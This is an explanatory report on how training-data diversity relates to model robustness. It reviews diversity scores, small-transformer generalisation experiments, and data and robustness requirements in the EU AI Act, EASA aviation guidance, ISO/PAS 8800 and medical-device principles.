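Even with a fixed similarity function, the user has to decide how much rare items count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces a family of scores for this purpose, each with an order q:

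(Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The original score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Low orders give more weight to rare items, and very high orders respond mainly to duplicates. If the ten hospitals' pictures are identical within each hospital and completely different between hospitals, the dataset scores 8.2 at order 0.1, 1.65 at order 1 and 1.1 at infinite order. A rule that required "a diversity score of at least 5" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the order and the similarity function.

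### A sharp change at about 120 degrees

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a threshold by training small transformers on artificial tasks. Each task is a list w of ten numbers with an L2 norm of 1, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The prompt gives example inputs x with their outputs y = w·x, and the model has to predict the output for a new input with its parameters fixed.

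Goddard and colleagues trained 12 models on tasks from a cap of the sphere, meaning all the points within an angle φ of a fixed point. The angle rose across the models from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°. Below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks inside their own cap. Above that, they did about equally well on every part of the sphere, including the side opposite the cap. The threshold was the same for models with two, three and ten layers, and for tasks with as few as three dimensions.

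The training data covered more of the possible tasks than "120° out of 180°" suggests. A cap of that size covers 75% of an ordinary sphere and 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions. Each missing task was also the exact reverse of a task in the cap, which may have made it easier. But this is true for any cap of 90° or more, so it can't explain why the change came at 120°.

A wide cap wasn't enough by itself. When Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of different training tasks from 4 to 2,048, models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Diversity also had a drawback. With few examples in the prompt, models trained on narrow caps outperformed ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks from those caps, because they had learned which tasks were likely. A statistically ideal learner for a given cap would always guess a task inside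 it, so it would fail on tasks outside. The transformers could generalise only because they hadn't fitted their training distribution that exactly.

The experiment is a reason not to assume that the benefits of diversity grow steadily in large models. A developer who gets nothing from a little more variety might still gain from a lot more. But the experiment gives no figure a developer could use. The threshold moved to about 135° when the outputs contained noise, and to about 60° or 135° in two versions with nonlinear tasks. Nobody knows how to measure the angle between tasks such as translating a letter and repairing a program, and Goddard and colleagues say that even the right notion of similarity is unclear beyond simple tasks. They also cite work in which transformers failed when the inputs shifted instead of the tasks.

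Other experiments found gradual improvement. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small transformers to work out what an output would have been if the input had been different. They measured diversity by the effective number of training settings, and error fell on both familiar and shifted data as that number rose. In Lin and colleagues' robot experiments, a smooth curve also fitted the scores as the number of places grew.

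### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the places and settings where the provider intends the system to work. Providers have to look for gaps in the data and for biases likely to harm people. Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of diversity, a threshold or a test of whether data are representative enough. It mentions cleaning and enriching data, but doesn't require adding noise.

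The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article sets no perturbation budget, attack or pass mark, and instead requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions and, under Article 13, the level of robustness for which they tested it. Article 15 doesn't require noise or adversarial training, and it allows providers to use backup systems to achieve robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say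 had received little attention.

As of December 2026, neither Article 10 nor Article 15 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set the date at 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply were late. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The two articles don't apply directly to some products, including aircraft and cars, so the requirements have to come through the rules for those industries.

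### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most specific of these texts. When EASA first proposed its approach, it wanted to shift attention to whether data are correct, complete and representative, and said the main challenge was guaranteeing that training on a sample carries over to real operations (Aviation Today, 2021).

In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA expects applicants for approval to do the following:

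- Keep the test data separate from the training data in safety-related systems, and ideally collect them from the real world, with artificial data added where appropriate.
- Define measures of robustness and acceptable levels for them.
- Test the model with disturbances likely in operation, such as sensor noise.
- Test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on out-of-distribution inputs and on adversarial ones.

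The guidance names kinds of tests, but the applicant sets the thresholds. It mentions noise mainly as something to test against. Retraining on adversarial inputs found during testing is an option.

EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do in operation than in development. One classical formula bounds the gap between the two error rates by

√[(v ln(2N/v) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

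where N is the number of training examples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. If v is one million, ten million examples guarantee only that the gap is below 55 percentage points. Getting it down to 5 points takes about 3.5 billion. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. With 10,000 independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts a model's true error within about 2 points of its measured error, with 99.9% confidence, whatever the model's size. But both guarantees assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation, so neither covers a new condition.

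Measuring whether data are complete is even harder. EASA commissioned a two-year study, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The study identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and tested existing methods on data that included air traffic control transcripts, pictures of aircraft damage and data for a drone collision-avoidance system. No method isolated any of the factors. The methods gave only vague information, which experts had to interpret, though most were useful as part of a wider assessment. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still finds no official guidelines on which tools or methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

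EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation that correspond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The comment period for a new version of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) closed in August. At a conference in September, EASA (2026) still presented both the specifications and the new version as proposals.

### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, makes the quality and completeness of data part of the safety argument that a manufacturer must build for a vehicle. It provides a framework for deriving requirements and tests from what the vehicle has to do, so it doesn't set one measure or threshold of diversity for every system or require training with noise.

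Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. Under these principles, datasets should be large enough and should represent the intended patients, including their age, sex and ethnicity. Test data should be independent of training data, and tests should cover important subgroups, clinical conditions and possible confounding factors. Confounding factors matter because a model may rely on shortcuts, such as recognising the hospital from the scan. The principles contain no figures and no recommendation to use altered data.

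### Meeting the wording and still failing

A developer could follow much of this wording and still produce a model that fails on a new or rare condition. Suppose a camera system will encounter fog 0.5% of the time. A representative sample of 10,000 pictures has about 50 in fog, and a model that misclassifies all of them but gets the rest right is still 99.5% accurate. Representative data copy the proportions in the population, while the experiments on rare groups favoured giving those groups much more weight. The word "sufficiently" in Article 10 allows developers to collect extra foggy pictures but doesn't clearly require it. A model can also learn a shortcut from representative data, as in the example of the two hospitals.

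Or suppose the data were representative of a hospital when the developer collected them, but the hospital replaces its scanner a year later. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, so a sharp drop in performance might still breach it. That depends on what level of robustness was "appropriate", which nobody has settled.

EASA's guidance leaves a narrower gap, because applicants must define the operating conditions and test outside them. The system could still fail within those conditions because of something nobody listed, such as low sun reflected from a wet runway. Tests with fog added by software may also miss problems that would occur in real fog, since accuracy under synthetic shifts poorly predicts accuracy under natural ones.

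### Requiring data or requiring results

One argument for rules about data is that an inspector can check some of them before anyone trains or uses the model. A simple count reveals a missing region or age group, while the resulting failures might take years to notice. Tests also need many examples to detect rare failures. For example, it takes roughly 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000.

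The argument for requiring results is that the properties of a dataset are poor predictors of performance. Adding a second hospital's X-rays often lowered worst-group accuracy, and when Feng and colleagues trained on more kinds of unsafe conversation, variety itself clearly helped with only two of seven new kinds. A rule that demanded more sources could therefore make some models worse. Requiring results also leaves developers free to use whatever works, including noise, pretraining or a smaller but better-balanced dataset.

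But a test measures performance only under the conditions in its data. If both the training set and the test set leave out fog, the model can still get a perfect score. Developers may also tune a model to a known test, and EASA warns that changing a model after a poor result may mean collecting a new test set. Rules about diversity therefore seem most useful when they apply to the test data, ideally with some conditions chosen by someone other than the developer and kept secret until the test. Article 10 already covers test data, and covers only test data for high-risk systems that don't learn from data, but it doesn't require anyone to report the worst result.
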